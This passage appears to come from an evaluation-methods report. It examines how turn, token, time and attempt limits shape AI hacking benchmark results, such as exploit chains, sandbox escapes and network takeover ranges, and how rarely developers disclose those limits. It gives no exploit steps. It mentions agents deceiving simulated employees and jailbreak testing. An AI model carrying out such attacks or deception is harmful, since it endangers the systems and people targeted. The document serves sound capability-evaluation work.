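- At least one of the four agents solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice the best single result, although all four used GPT-4.1. The model could therefore solve many tasks that it failed in OpenHands, but those successes came from new attempts with different scaffolds rather than from longer attempts.
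- When the agent also received a record of where the program crashed, its success rate in OpenHands rose to 13.1%, and with the repair as well it reached 17.1%, still within 100 turns. The extra information saves searching, which would help an agent short of turns, but it also makes the problem easier to understand.

A direct test would resume the unfinished runs, let them continue to, say, turn 300, and record when each success occurs. The control would be fresh 100-turn attempts at the same tasks, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. If neither group solved much, the plateau would be real. If the resumed runs did better than the fresh ones, the cap had been stopping agents that were making progress. If the fresh attempts did better, the agents had probably been stuck on a bad approach and needed a new start more than extra turns.

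### The same cap in messages

Other evaluators who rerun CyberGym have to convert its turn cap into the units their own software uses. The *CyberGym* version in Inspect Evals, AISI's open-source collection of benchmarks for Inspect, limits the number of messages. Its developers chose 202 to match the paper's 100 turns, allowing two opening messages and two messages for each turn with one tool call. An agent that calls two tools in every turn would use three messages per turn and run out after 66 turns.

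In May 2026, GPT-4.1 reproduced 11.6% of the flaws in this version, or 175 tasks, compared with 141 in the paper. It had no internet access, so it could not install new software as it had in the GraphicsMagick example, but the test machine came with some security tools. The nominal cap was the same, so the remaining explanations for the difference are the scaffold, the tools and chance. If this version uses Inspect's standard agent, which prompts a model to continue after it stops, GPT-4.1 may have succeeded in some runs it would otherwise have abandoned. According to Inspect Evals, results from before April 2026 are invalid because a bug made the evaluator test the wrong input file.

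### ExploitBench counts turns, not hours

CyberGym tests agents only up to the crash, which is near the bottom of ExploitBench's scale. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives the agent the source code, a short description and the patch for each one. Lee and Brumley credit 16 capabilities, arranged in five tiers. The agent first has to reach the faulty code and then trigger the flaw. Next it has to gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region meant to contain such damage, and then to memory outside it. In the top tier, the agent takes control of the program and runs code of its choice.

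An attempt lasts at most 300 turns. Each model has three attempts per flaw and gets credit for every capability it shows in any of them, so its score for a flaw can reflect up to 900 turns. Lee and Brumley record time, tokens and cost but don't limit them.

The paper rejects a cost cap because prices differ so much between models, and a time limit because it would penalise models whose provider was slow that day. Its measurements support the objection to a time limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 first reached the faulty code after an average of 32 turns and under 3 minutes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 144 turns and nearly 4 hours. Gemini needed about 4.5 times as many turns but over 80 times as long. GPT-5.5 gained access to memory outside the sandbox in only two runs, after an average of 181 turns and 7.7 hours. A six-hour limit would have ended at least one of those runs before its best result.

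Measuring effort in turns rather than time has less of an advantage at higher tiers. Lee and Brumley report that models reaching the same tier differ about twofold in turns and more than tenfold in time, but not every tier fits both figures. Turns to reach the faulty code also differ by more than fourfold, and average times to gain memory access inside the sandbox range only from about 1 hour to 2 hours 21 minutes. A turn is also not quite the "same unit of effort" that Lee and Brumley call it, because a model can think briefly or at length before each command. CyberGym's agents show how much the work per turn can vary.

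Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran code of its own choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models did so in the main test. Lee and Brumley argue that the public models lacked reasoning ability rather than turns. Most failed runs did not end near the 300-turn cap, and Mythos Preview succeeded under the same cap, usually between turns 110 and 200.

The argument is persuasive about the cap itself, since agents that stop with turns to spare would not use a higher one. It is weaker evidence of what the models could have done had they continued. In a second test, the scaffold prompted models that had stopped to continue and reminded them to submit partial results. GPT-5.5 gained memory access inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because failed calls to the provider ended more of its runs early.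 The main test also had no compaction, so a full context window may have stopped some runs before turn 300.

Lee and Brumley add that each step up the scale takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, which they see as a sign of limited reasoning. But turns rise more slowly in their description of Mythos Preview's successful runs. The model got its first results within about 40 turns, reached controlled memory access inside the sandbox by turn 60, and completed the full exploit by turn 110 to 200. If turns did grow tenfold at each step, a fixed budget would be a very plausible reason for models to stall.

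The 300-turn cap probably did matter for Mythos Preview. In the runs where the model gained access to memory outside the sandbox, it first did so at turn 206 on average, with a standard deviation of 67. With an average that close to the cap and a spread that wide, some other runs would probably have reached this point with more turns. CyberGym's cap of 100 turns would have prevented nearly all of the model's complete exploits.

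### ExploitGym and OpenAI's removal of the time limit

ExploitGym, a separate benchmark from ExploitBench, does have a time limit, which Lee and Brumley give as two hours, or six for top models. Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that in the original tests, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). Some models gave up long before the two hours were over, so it made sense to reserve the six-hour limit for those most likely to use it. But part of the gap between the strongest models and the rest may come from the longer limit.

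The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. OpenAI capped tokens for this comparison but dropped the time limit. It gives no reason, but may have done so because it plots the success rate against the number of output tokens, and a time limit would have ended attempts at arbitrary points along that curve. Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and OpenAI found it both more successful than Sol and more efficient with tokens.

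Astra's 42.4% is about two and a half times Mythos Preview's original 17%, but the test conditions also differed. OpenAI used an updated version of the benchmark with 869 tasks instead of 898. That version is stricter in that it keeps the test machine offline throughout and does not let the agent install software during the run. Removing the time limit, however, makes the test more lenient. Separating the effect of the limit from that of the model would require running Astra with a two-hour limit or Mythos Preview without one.

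Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol as reported by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw, while Lee and Brumley had allowed three. OpenAI's card mentions no turn cap or time limit for this test. A model gets full credit for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of the five attempts, and otherwise gets credit in proportion to the capabilities it showed. Sol's 78.5% is therefore its average progress across the flaws, not the share it fully exploited.

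Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested, so the limits no longer affect its score. OpenAI suspects that part of the result comes from memorization. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead ran its code by using a different published V8 flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra still achieved full code execution much more often than Sol, with far fewer output tokens, so its lead does not depend on memorized old flaws.

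### CVE-Bench and BountyBench

CVE-Bench and BountyBench are older and smaller, with 40 tasks each. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. The best agents exploited up to 13% of them. By September 2026 OpenAI had stopped using CVE-Bench because its models did too well on it for the results to be informative.

BountyBench uses flaws for which companies paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In separate tasks, Zhang, Ji and colleagues at Stanford asked agents to find a new flaw, exploit one described in a report, and repair one. The agent works in a loop until it submits its answer. The researchers varied how much they told the agent, from nothing to the full report, but did not vary the budget. With the full report, three agents built on Cybench's design exploited between 40% and 67.5% of the flaws, compared with 57.5%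 for Claude Code and 32.5% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex also refused 11.2% of the time, which changing the turn or time limit cannot correct.

In the table, a dash means only that the accounts cited above give no figure for the limit.

| Test and evaluator | Flaws | Limit per attempt | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues) | 1,507 in open-source programs | 100 turns, about $2 on average with GPT-4.1 | 22.0% of a 300-task subset, GPT-5 |
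| CyberGym (Inspect Evals) | The same 1,507 | 202 messages | 11.6%, GPT-4.1 (only model listed) |
| ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) | 41 in V8 | 300 turns, three attempts combined | Full code execution on 18 of 41, Mythos Preview |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | The same 41 | –, five attempts combined | 100%, GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) | 898 in programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 2 hours, or 6 for top models | 157 of 898, Mythos Preview |
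| ExploitGym (OpenAI) | 869 in an updated version | Token cap, no time limit | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra |
| CVE-Bench (Zhu and colleagues) | 40 in web applications | – | 13% |
| BountyBench (Zhang, Ji and colleagues) | 40 in 25 systems | – | 67.5% of exploit tasks |

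## Limits that AI developers set and disclose in their own tests

AI developers publish the results of hacking tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach this level.

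A test with too small a budget could miss either ability. OpenAI acknowledges this in general terms by calling its results a lower bound and listing "longer rollouts" among the changes that might reveal more. But it does not state how long an attempt could last for most of its cyber tests.

### What OpenAI states about GPT-6 Astra's tests

The table covers the tests by OpenAI and by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. A dash means the card's text gives no figure.

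| Test | Tasks | Attempts and scoring | Limit on an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | 5, results combined | – |
| ExploitBench, internal set | V8 flaws disclosed June to August 2026 | – | – |
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | – | – |
| ExploitGym | 869 flaws | – | Token cap of unstated size, no time limit |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs to reverse engineer | pass@1 and pass@4 | – |
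| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets like OpenAI's own systems | – | – |
| Expert-supervised browser test | One browser | – | –, succeeded after 29 hours, then 12 more |
| Expert-supervised kernel test | One operating system kernel | – | –, succeeded within 12 hours |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 226 challenges | – | – |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 10 scenarios | Average, and solved at least once | – |
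| Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | 22 challenges | Average, and solved at least once | – |

ExploitGym is the only one of these tests for which OpenAI mentions a token cap. OpenAI plots the success rate against output tokens but does not state whether the cap also counts input tokens. This could make a large difference, because an agent that writes 500 tokens per turn produces 50,000 output tokens in 100 turns but may read several million input tokens.

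OpenAI reports more about reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. It ran ExploitBench at several effort levels and the expert-supervised tests at a level called Ultra. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 also shows how performance changes with effort. But at a higher setting, the model uses more tokens on each turn, so under a fixed token cap it gets fewer turns. Scores by effort level therefore can't show how the same model would perform with twice as many turns or hours.

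The grader can also limit a score, whatever the budget. On SEC-bench Pro, the agent has to find a flaw in the JavaScript engine of Chrome or Firefox and write an input that demonstrates it. The public grader runs this input on the vulnerable version, on a version with the target flaw fixed and on the latest version. OpenAI found that this grader could not reliably trace a crash to the right source files, which capped the scores. OpenAI added a second AI agent that reads the record of the attempt and checks whether fixing those files stops the input from working. With the public grader alone, a model's score could have stopped rising as the budget grew, even if the model kept finding more flaws.

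Between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI also changed its ExploitBench scoring to match the benchmark's public leaderboard, and updated the software that runs the test. It says the changes slightly raise scores overall, so the GPT-5.6 Sol results in the newer card are the better comparison for Astra.

### How the scoring rule changes a result

Scores on SRE-Bench depend on the number of attempts allowed. The agent gets a compiled program without its source code, and it gets credit only if it meets all six objectives that test whether it has understood the program. OpenAI reports that, with four attempts per program, Astra solved 260 of 262 programs (99.2%) and Sol solved 180 (68.7%).

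A pass@4 of 99.2% is compatible with quite different single-attempt success rates. If Astra always solved the same 260 programs and never the other two, its average on a single attempt would also be 99.2%. If all the programs were equally hard for it, the chance p of success on one attempt would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.992,

which gives p ≈ 0.70. Any mix of easier and harder programs gives an average between these two values, provided that the attempts are independent and ignoring the effect of chance on the measured scores. The same calculation for Sol gives an average between 25% and 69%.

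Two models 30 points apart at pass@4 could be as little as about 2 points apart on a single attempt, or as much as 74. OpenAI also plots pass@1 for SRE-Bench, so readers can see the single-attempt gap there. If a developer published only pass@4, readers could not tell a model that nearly always succeeds on a single attempt from one that fails three times in ten.

Astra and Sol each had four attempts, but Sol used far more output tokens and still solved fewer programs. OpenAI adds up the output tokens over all four attempts, and Astra's total was about a quarter of Sol's. Astra's four attempts together therefore used about as many as Sol used in one attempt on average.

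If none of the five attempts earns full credit, the ExploitBench evaluator counts every distinct capability that the agent showed in any of them. For example, if one attempt shows 8 of the 16 capabilities and a second shows 6, including two new ones, the combined score is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, although no single attempt got beyond 50%. SRE-Bench does not combine partial results, so an agent that meets three objectives in one attempt and the other three in the next has not solved the program.

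The two exploit benchmarks also differ in their criteria for success. On ExploitGym, a second AI agent checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw, and partial progress earns nothing. Under those rules, the ExploitBench attempt in which Astra used a different V8 flaw from memory would have failed. Along with the differences in tasks and limits, this is one reason a model can score 100% on one benchmark and 42.4% on the other.

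The better scoring rule depends on the attack. Someone building a browser exploit on their own computer loses only tokens and time when an attempt fails, so success in any of several attempts is a reasonable measure. An intruder in a company's network may set off an alarm with the first mistake, so the average success rate of single attempts is a better guide. Anthropic used averages for Cybench, so its extra attempts made the estimate more precise but did not raise the expected score.

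OpenAI uses the opposite rule when it tests Astra's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model give forbidden help. Astra passes only if it resists all n attacks, so the attacker needs just one success, as in pass@k. OpenAI plots the pass rate against n, which it calls the attacker's budget. A model that resists each attack with 99% probability, independently of the others, would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

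### Long runs under expert supervision

In OpenAI's least restricted tests, Astra was asked to attack a browser and an operating system kernel. It had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the agent that work on parts of the problem. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

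After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official stable version, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

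With a 29-hour limit, OpenAI would have had an exploit for a weakened browser but no evidence about the real one. The two-hour limit for most models in the original ExploitGym tests would have ended the attempt much earlier. At the pace of the models in those tests, a single agent would make roughly 5,000 to 13,000 calls in 41 hours, compared with ExploitBench's original cap of 300 turns.

Hours are a poor measure of effort here because the number of subagents can vary. Forty-one hours could mean 41 agent-hours or, if all 64 subagents ran throughout, more than 2,600. OpenAI does not state how many subagents ran, how many tokens they used, what the runs cost, or how many runs or targets ended in failure. The two successes show that Astra has the capability the Critical threshold covers, but they do not give a success rate.

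### What Irregular reports

Irregular tested Astra on three sets of tasks, without internet access. Its Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks, while CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber are closer to real operations.

For CyScenarioBench, Irregular studies real incidents, maps out the attackers' decisions and builds new simulated networks around them. *CyScenarioBench* describes networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive. In some scenarios, the agent has to extract a password from a recorded meeting. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

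Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and OpenAI's card reports that Sol solved 6. Unsolved scenarios add nothing to the average, so if all ten count equally, Astra averaged about 66% on the nine it solved and Sol averaged 45% on its six. Astra therefore solved more scenarios and was also more reliable on the ones it solved, and each change accounts for about half of the 32-point gain.

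The number of scenarios solved at least once is hard to interpret because neither company states how many attempts each scenario got. A scenario that a model solves 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in 5 attempts, 65% in 10 and 88% in 20. The average success rate does not rise just because a model gets more attempts. It also suits these scenarios better, since the defensive tools respond to what the agent does and a real intruder could not start again unnoticed.

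Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench does not fully explore how "different sampling regimes and inference parameters" affect performance, which would include the number of attempts and the reasoning setting. The benchmark also does not comprehensively cover teams of agents. OpenAI's browser and kernel tests allowed up to 64 subagents, so the CyScenarioBench results may understate what Astra could do with a similar setup.

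FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and devices. The agent gets a goal that the evaluator can verify, such as changing a protected message on a phone, but nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular also gives success rates by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
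| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is evidently a rough guide. If a tight budget had been the main obstacle, success rates would probably have fallen with difficulty, unless Irregular gave the harder challenges a larger budget.

Every Cybench task has a known solution, but a FrontierCyber target may have no flaw that would achieve the goal, so the highest possible score on FrontierCyber is unknown. A failure could also mean that the model lacks the skill or that the attempt ended too early. Without knowing the budget, a reader can't judge how thoroughly the model searched.

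Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw it break into a hardened browser and a hardened kernel. The targets may have differed in difficulty, but OpenAI's runs also had web access, many subagents and up to 41 hours. The card does not state Irregular's budget. If Irregular's attempts were much shorter, the limits alone could explain the disagreement. That budget is the most important number missing from the card, because the Critical threshold is specifically about hardened targets.

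According to OpenAI, Irregular also estimated that across its tests, each successful solution by Astra cost roughly a third as much as one by Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models. The comparison therefore reflects token use, and a buyer would have to adjust it for actual prices. Neither company gives the cost in dollars.

The figure could also have two meanings. If it includes the cost of failed attempts, part of the saving comes from failing less often. Had both models spent the same total on FrontierCyber, Astra's cost per solved challenge would have been 40% of Sol's because it solved 86 challenges instead of 34. If the figure covers only successful attempts, those attempts cost about a third as much. Irregular wrote that "successful runs" were substantially less expensive, which suggests the second meaning. Someone planning an attack would want the figure that includes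 failed attempts, because an attacker pays for those too.

### How often published sources state their limits

McFadyen and colleagues checked how often benchmark papers, developers' model cards and announcements, and well-known leaderboards disclose the limits behind their scores. The newest entries date from May 2026, before the Astra card.

| Detail | Sources that do not give it, of 61 |
|---|---|
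| Turn cap | 57 (93%) |
| Cost cap | 57 (93%) |
| Time limit | 47 (77%) |
| Token budget | 42 (69%) |
| Attempts per task | 34 (56%) |
| Submissions per attempt | 28 (46%) |

The audit covers seven benchmarks. Five are outside cybersecurity: TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. The other two are AISI's CTF suite and its cyber range The Last Ones, and the percentages include both. A document that reports results on two benchmarks counts twice.

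All six cyber entries in McFadyen and colleagues' audit describe AISI's tests, some run with Irregular. Three give a token budget, four give the number of attempts, and none gives a turn cap or time limit. The audit includes no hacking test that a developer ran on its own model, so its percentages can't show how often developers disclose limits in such tests. The percentages are better evidence of developers' general habits.

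Disclosure of these limits varies by company. The audit has 11 entries for OpenAI's model cards and product announcements, and none gives a token, turn, time or cost limit. The entry for GPT-5.2, based on OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), records only one submission per attempt on HealthBench. The four Google DeepMind entries, which include the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, also lack all four limits. Of Anthropic's eight entries, one gives a token budget and four give time limits, which are TerminalBench's defaults.

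Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview discloses limits for some benchmarks but not others. It gives a limit of 1 million tokens per task on TerminalBench, with up to four hours on a newer version of that benchmark, but no limit on SWE-Bench Pro. Meta has no entry in the audit, but McFadyen and colleagues cite its safety report for the model Muse Spark as evidence that extra computation can improve results on cyber tests.

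The percentages don't distinguish evaluations that had no cap from those that had one but didn't report it. For example, the 93% of sources that don't mention a turn cap may include some that didn't use one. The paper that introduced TerminalBench 2.0 avoids this ambiguity by stating that its tests had no token or turn cap.

Fourteen sources give a time limit, but that count overstates disclosure because eight of them give only a 30-second timeout on each tool call, which does not limit the whole attempt. Only six of the 61 sources, or about 10%, state how long an attempt could last. Token budgets also differ in what they cover, with some counting all tokens in an attempt and others only the output of a single reply.

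Organisations that don't sell models supply most of the useful figures. Nineteen of the 61 sources give information on token budgets, including at least eight from Epoch AI, a research group that runs FrontierMath, and three from AISI. These groups have good reason to disclose their limits because they compare models from several companies and have to show that the comparison is fair.

### Reasons for leaving limits out

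OpenAI does not name the software in Sandbox Bench because all but one of the flaws in it were previously unknown and the software's makers need time to fix them. It leaves out product names and exploit methods from the expert-supervised tests for the same reason. This justifies hiding the targets but does not explain omitting the token cap, which would show roughly how much effort an exploit took without revealing where any flaw is. OpenAI gives no reason for leaving the budgets out.

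OpenAI is more open about limits in other parts of its safety work. In a test of AI research skills, Astra had five hours to improve a small language model with one H100 chip, and OpenAI notes that the full version of the test allows ten. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks. Confidentiality is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason it discloses less about limits in its hacking tests. The research test measures how much the agent can improve the model in five hours, so the time limit is part of the question. In a hacking test, the limit can seem like a technical setting that only decides when to stop, so a developer may leave it out without intending to hide anything.

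Undisclosed limits matter least when a model succeeds. Readers don't need to know the token cap to accept that Astra broke into a browser. The same is true of its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the cyber tests that informed the Critical rating from additional ones. Both models meet the Critical threshold, according to a passage from the card quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and a larger budget could only strengthen that conclusion.

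The limits matter much more when a developer concludes that a model can't do something. GPT-5.6 Sol, released before Astra, did not reach the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and argued that this gave defenders an opportunity. The difference may well be real, but tight limits would produce the same pattern, because finding a flaw usually takes less work than building a full exploit. On ExploitBench, for example, a cap of 100 turns would have let Mythos Preview trigger flaws but cut off nearly all of its complete exploits.

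## Token budgets used by government institutes

Unlike most developers, the UK's AISI publishes a token budget with most of its hacking results. It allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it tracks progress over several years, 50 million on its harder CTF tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025), counts tokens by its own formula, and its budget of 1 million probably allows a longer attempt than AISI's 2.5 million.

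### AISI's three budgets

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) gives all three budgets and the number of attempts for each result.

| Budget per attempt | Tasks | Attempts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | Short, self-contained tasks | 10 per task for models up to Claude Opus 4, 5 from GPT-5 on | Comparing models over time |
| 50 million tokens | The harder short tasks (practitioner and expert level) | 5 per task | Showing what recent models can do with more room |
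| 100 million tokens | Cyber ranges | 10 for the newest models, 5 for several older ones | Long attacks with many linked steps |

The results at 2.5 million tokens go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022. To compare models over time, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of the 96 tasks that the suite had by July 2026. Of these 70, 18 need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Task counts differ between AISI's publications because the suite has grown and AISI often uses only part of it. The suite had 47 tasks in December 2024, and McFadyen and colleagues used 71.

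The 50-million-token budget comes from an experiment with Irregular. An average attempt at that limit cost about $10, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. In AISI's next results, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The news site The Decoder reported that this gap is within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's own two scores.

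A larger token budget does not always change how models compare, even if it shows more of what they can do. In July, AISI compared two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models to find the closest match for each. At 2.5 million tokens, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5. The matches stayed the same at 50 million tokens on all 96 tasks.

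The same token budget can cost very different amounts depending on the model. A 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' list prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts would cost about $850 with Opus and $12 with DeepSeek. Under a $12 cap for all ten attempts, Opus would get about 1.4 million tokens per attempt at the same average price.

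### Time horizons and the 2.5-million-token cap

AISI keeps the smallest budget mainly to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes at a given success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) uses a success rate of 80%. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so with 2.5 million tokens it should succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

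To find the horizon, AISI fits a logistic curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. If t is the time an expert needs, a simple version of the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a reflects how capable the model is overall and b how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives

ln t = (a − ln 4) / b,

and this t is the 80% horizon. The method needs tasks that are long enough for the model to start failing. If the model solves everything, the data cannot determine a or b, and the horizon could be any length beyond the longest task.

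AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are so high that the institute can't calculate time horizons. A constant budget also lets it compare a model from 2026 with one from 2024. AISI describes the cap as relatively low and acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do.

With a fixed token budget, a model's time horizon depends on its efficiency as well as its skill. Suppose one model needs 4 million tokens for a two-hour task and its successor needs 2 million. Only the successor solves the task under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, although both would solve it with 5 million. The trend at 2.5 million tokens therefore combines growth in what models can do with a fall in the tokens they need.

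In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. When AISI later recalculated cyber horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens, they were longer and rose faster.

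Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the 4.7-month trend. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the cap alone caused its earlier failures on that task.

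These results give a rough lower bound on the two models' abilities but no reliable upper bound. If Mythos Preview had five attempts at each of the six tasks, it succeeded 30 times out of 30. A model with a true success rate of 90% would get the same result about 4% of the time, so a perfect record leaves some doubt about Mythos Preview's reliability on tasks of this length. The record also provides no information about tasks that take several days. AISI has few human timings for the six tasks, and could not yet tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

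The same results show that the newest models have become more efficient in their use of tokens. A model that solves an eight-hour task within 2.5 million tokens uses at most about 310,000 tokens per hour of expert work, whereas AISI generally found across models that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens. At least on these six tasks, the cap cuts off much less of Mythos Preview's work than it did for earlier models.

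Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the longest tasks but scored 73% on expert-level tasks, even with 20 times as many tokens. The two results are consistent because the expert level refers to the knowledge a task requires, not its length. A long task may consist of routine steps, while a short one may depend on a rare insight. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, so a time horizon is a poor guide to performance on any single task.

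### Full completions of The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without any credentials. The 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI's chart groups them under nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The weaknesses are common in real organisations and include outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials.

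The table lists full completions within 100 million tokens. The version matters because developers often give AISI a model before its training is finished.

| Model and version | Published | Full completions | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5, first result | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, later result | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
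| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 steps |
| Claude Opus 5, early snapshot | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | – |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model, which doubled the number of completions to 6 out of 10. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also supplied this checkpoint to its partners, so the result describes a model that people outside the company could use.

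In its May results, AISI calls the OpenAI model GPT-5.5 but labels it GPT-5.5-Cyber in the chart. The third completion may therefore come from a different version of the model, and a change from two to three could also easily be chance.

Opus 5 has the highest figure. In an account reproduced in Anthropic's July system card, AISI describes the model as comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview on this range, but gives no separate count for Mythos 5. AISI tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, so the released model might do slightly better or worse. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 has no section on AISI's ranges.

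Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 44% to 97% for 8 in 10. If two checkpoints both had a true success rate of 45%, their results in ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The increase from 3 to 6 successes is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was better. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range that the first could not finish, which makes the improvement much more likely to be real.

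A full completion requires all 32 steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. If each step independently had the same chance q of success, the chance of completing all 32 would be q³². A 30% completion rate would then require q to be about 96.3%, and an 80% rate about 99.3%. This is a simplification, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry a failed one.

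Average progress uses more of the information in each attempt than the number of completions does. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps with three completions, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. If the agent had been equally likely to fail at every step, they would have averaged about 12. The failures therefore came later than that assumption predicts. The agent may have met harder steps in the second half of the attack, or some attempts may have run out of tokens there.

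The budget was a plausible obstacle, since no model in AISI's tests completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and expected further gains beyond that. Even Opus 5's score of 8 out of 10 applies only to the budget used, since AISI wrote in Anthropic's card that higher token limits would probably improve performance.

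Older models had less opportunity to finish. AISI gave Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million. Each model's average line can shift at 10 million simply because it covers fewer attempts beyond that point. AISI ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, a third of the lowest budget at which any model has finished. It is therefore unsurprising that neither finished, although GPT-4o's progress had levelled off early and a larger budget would probably not have changed much.

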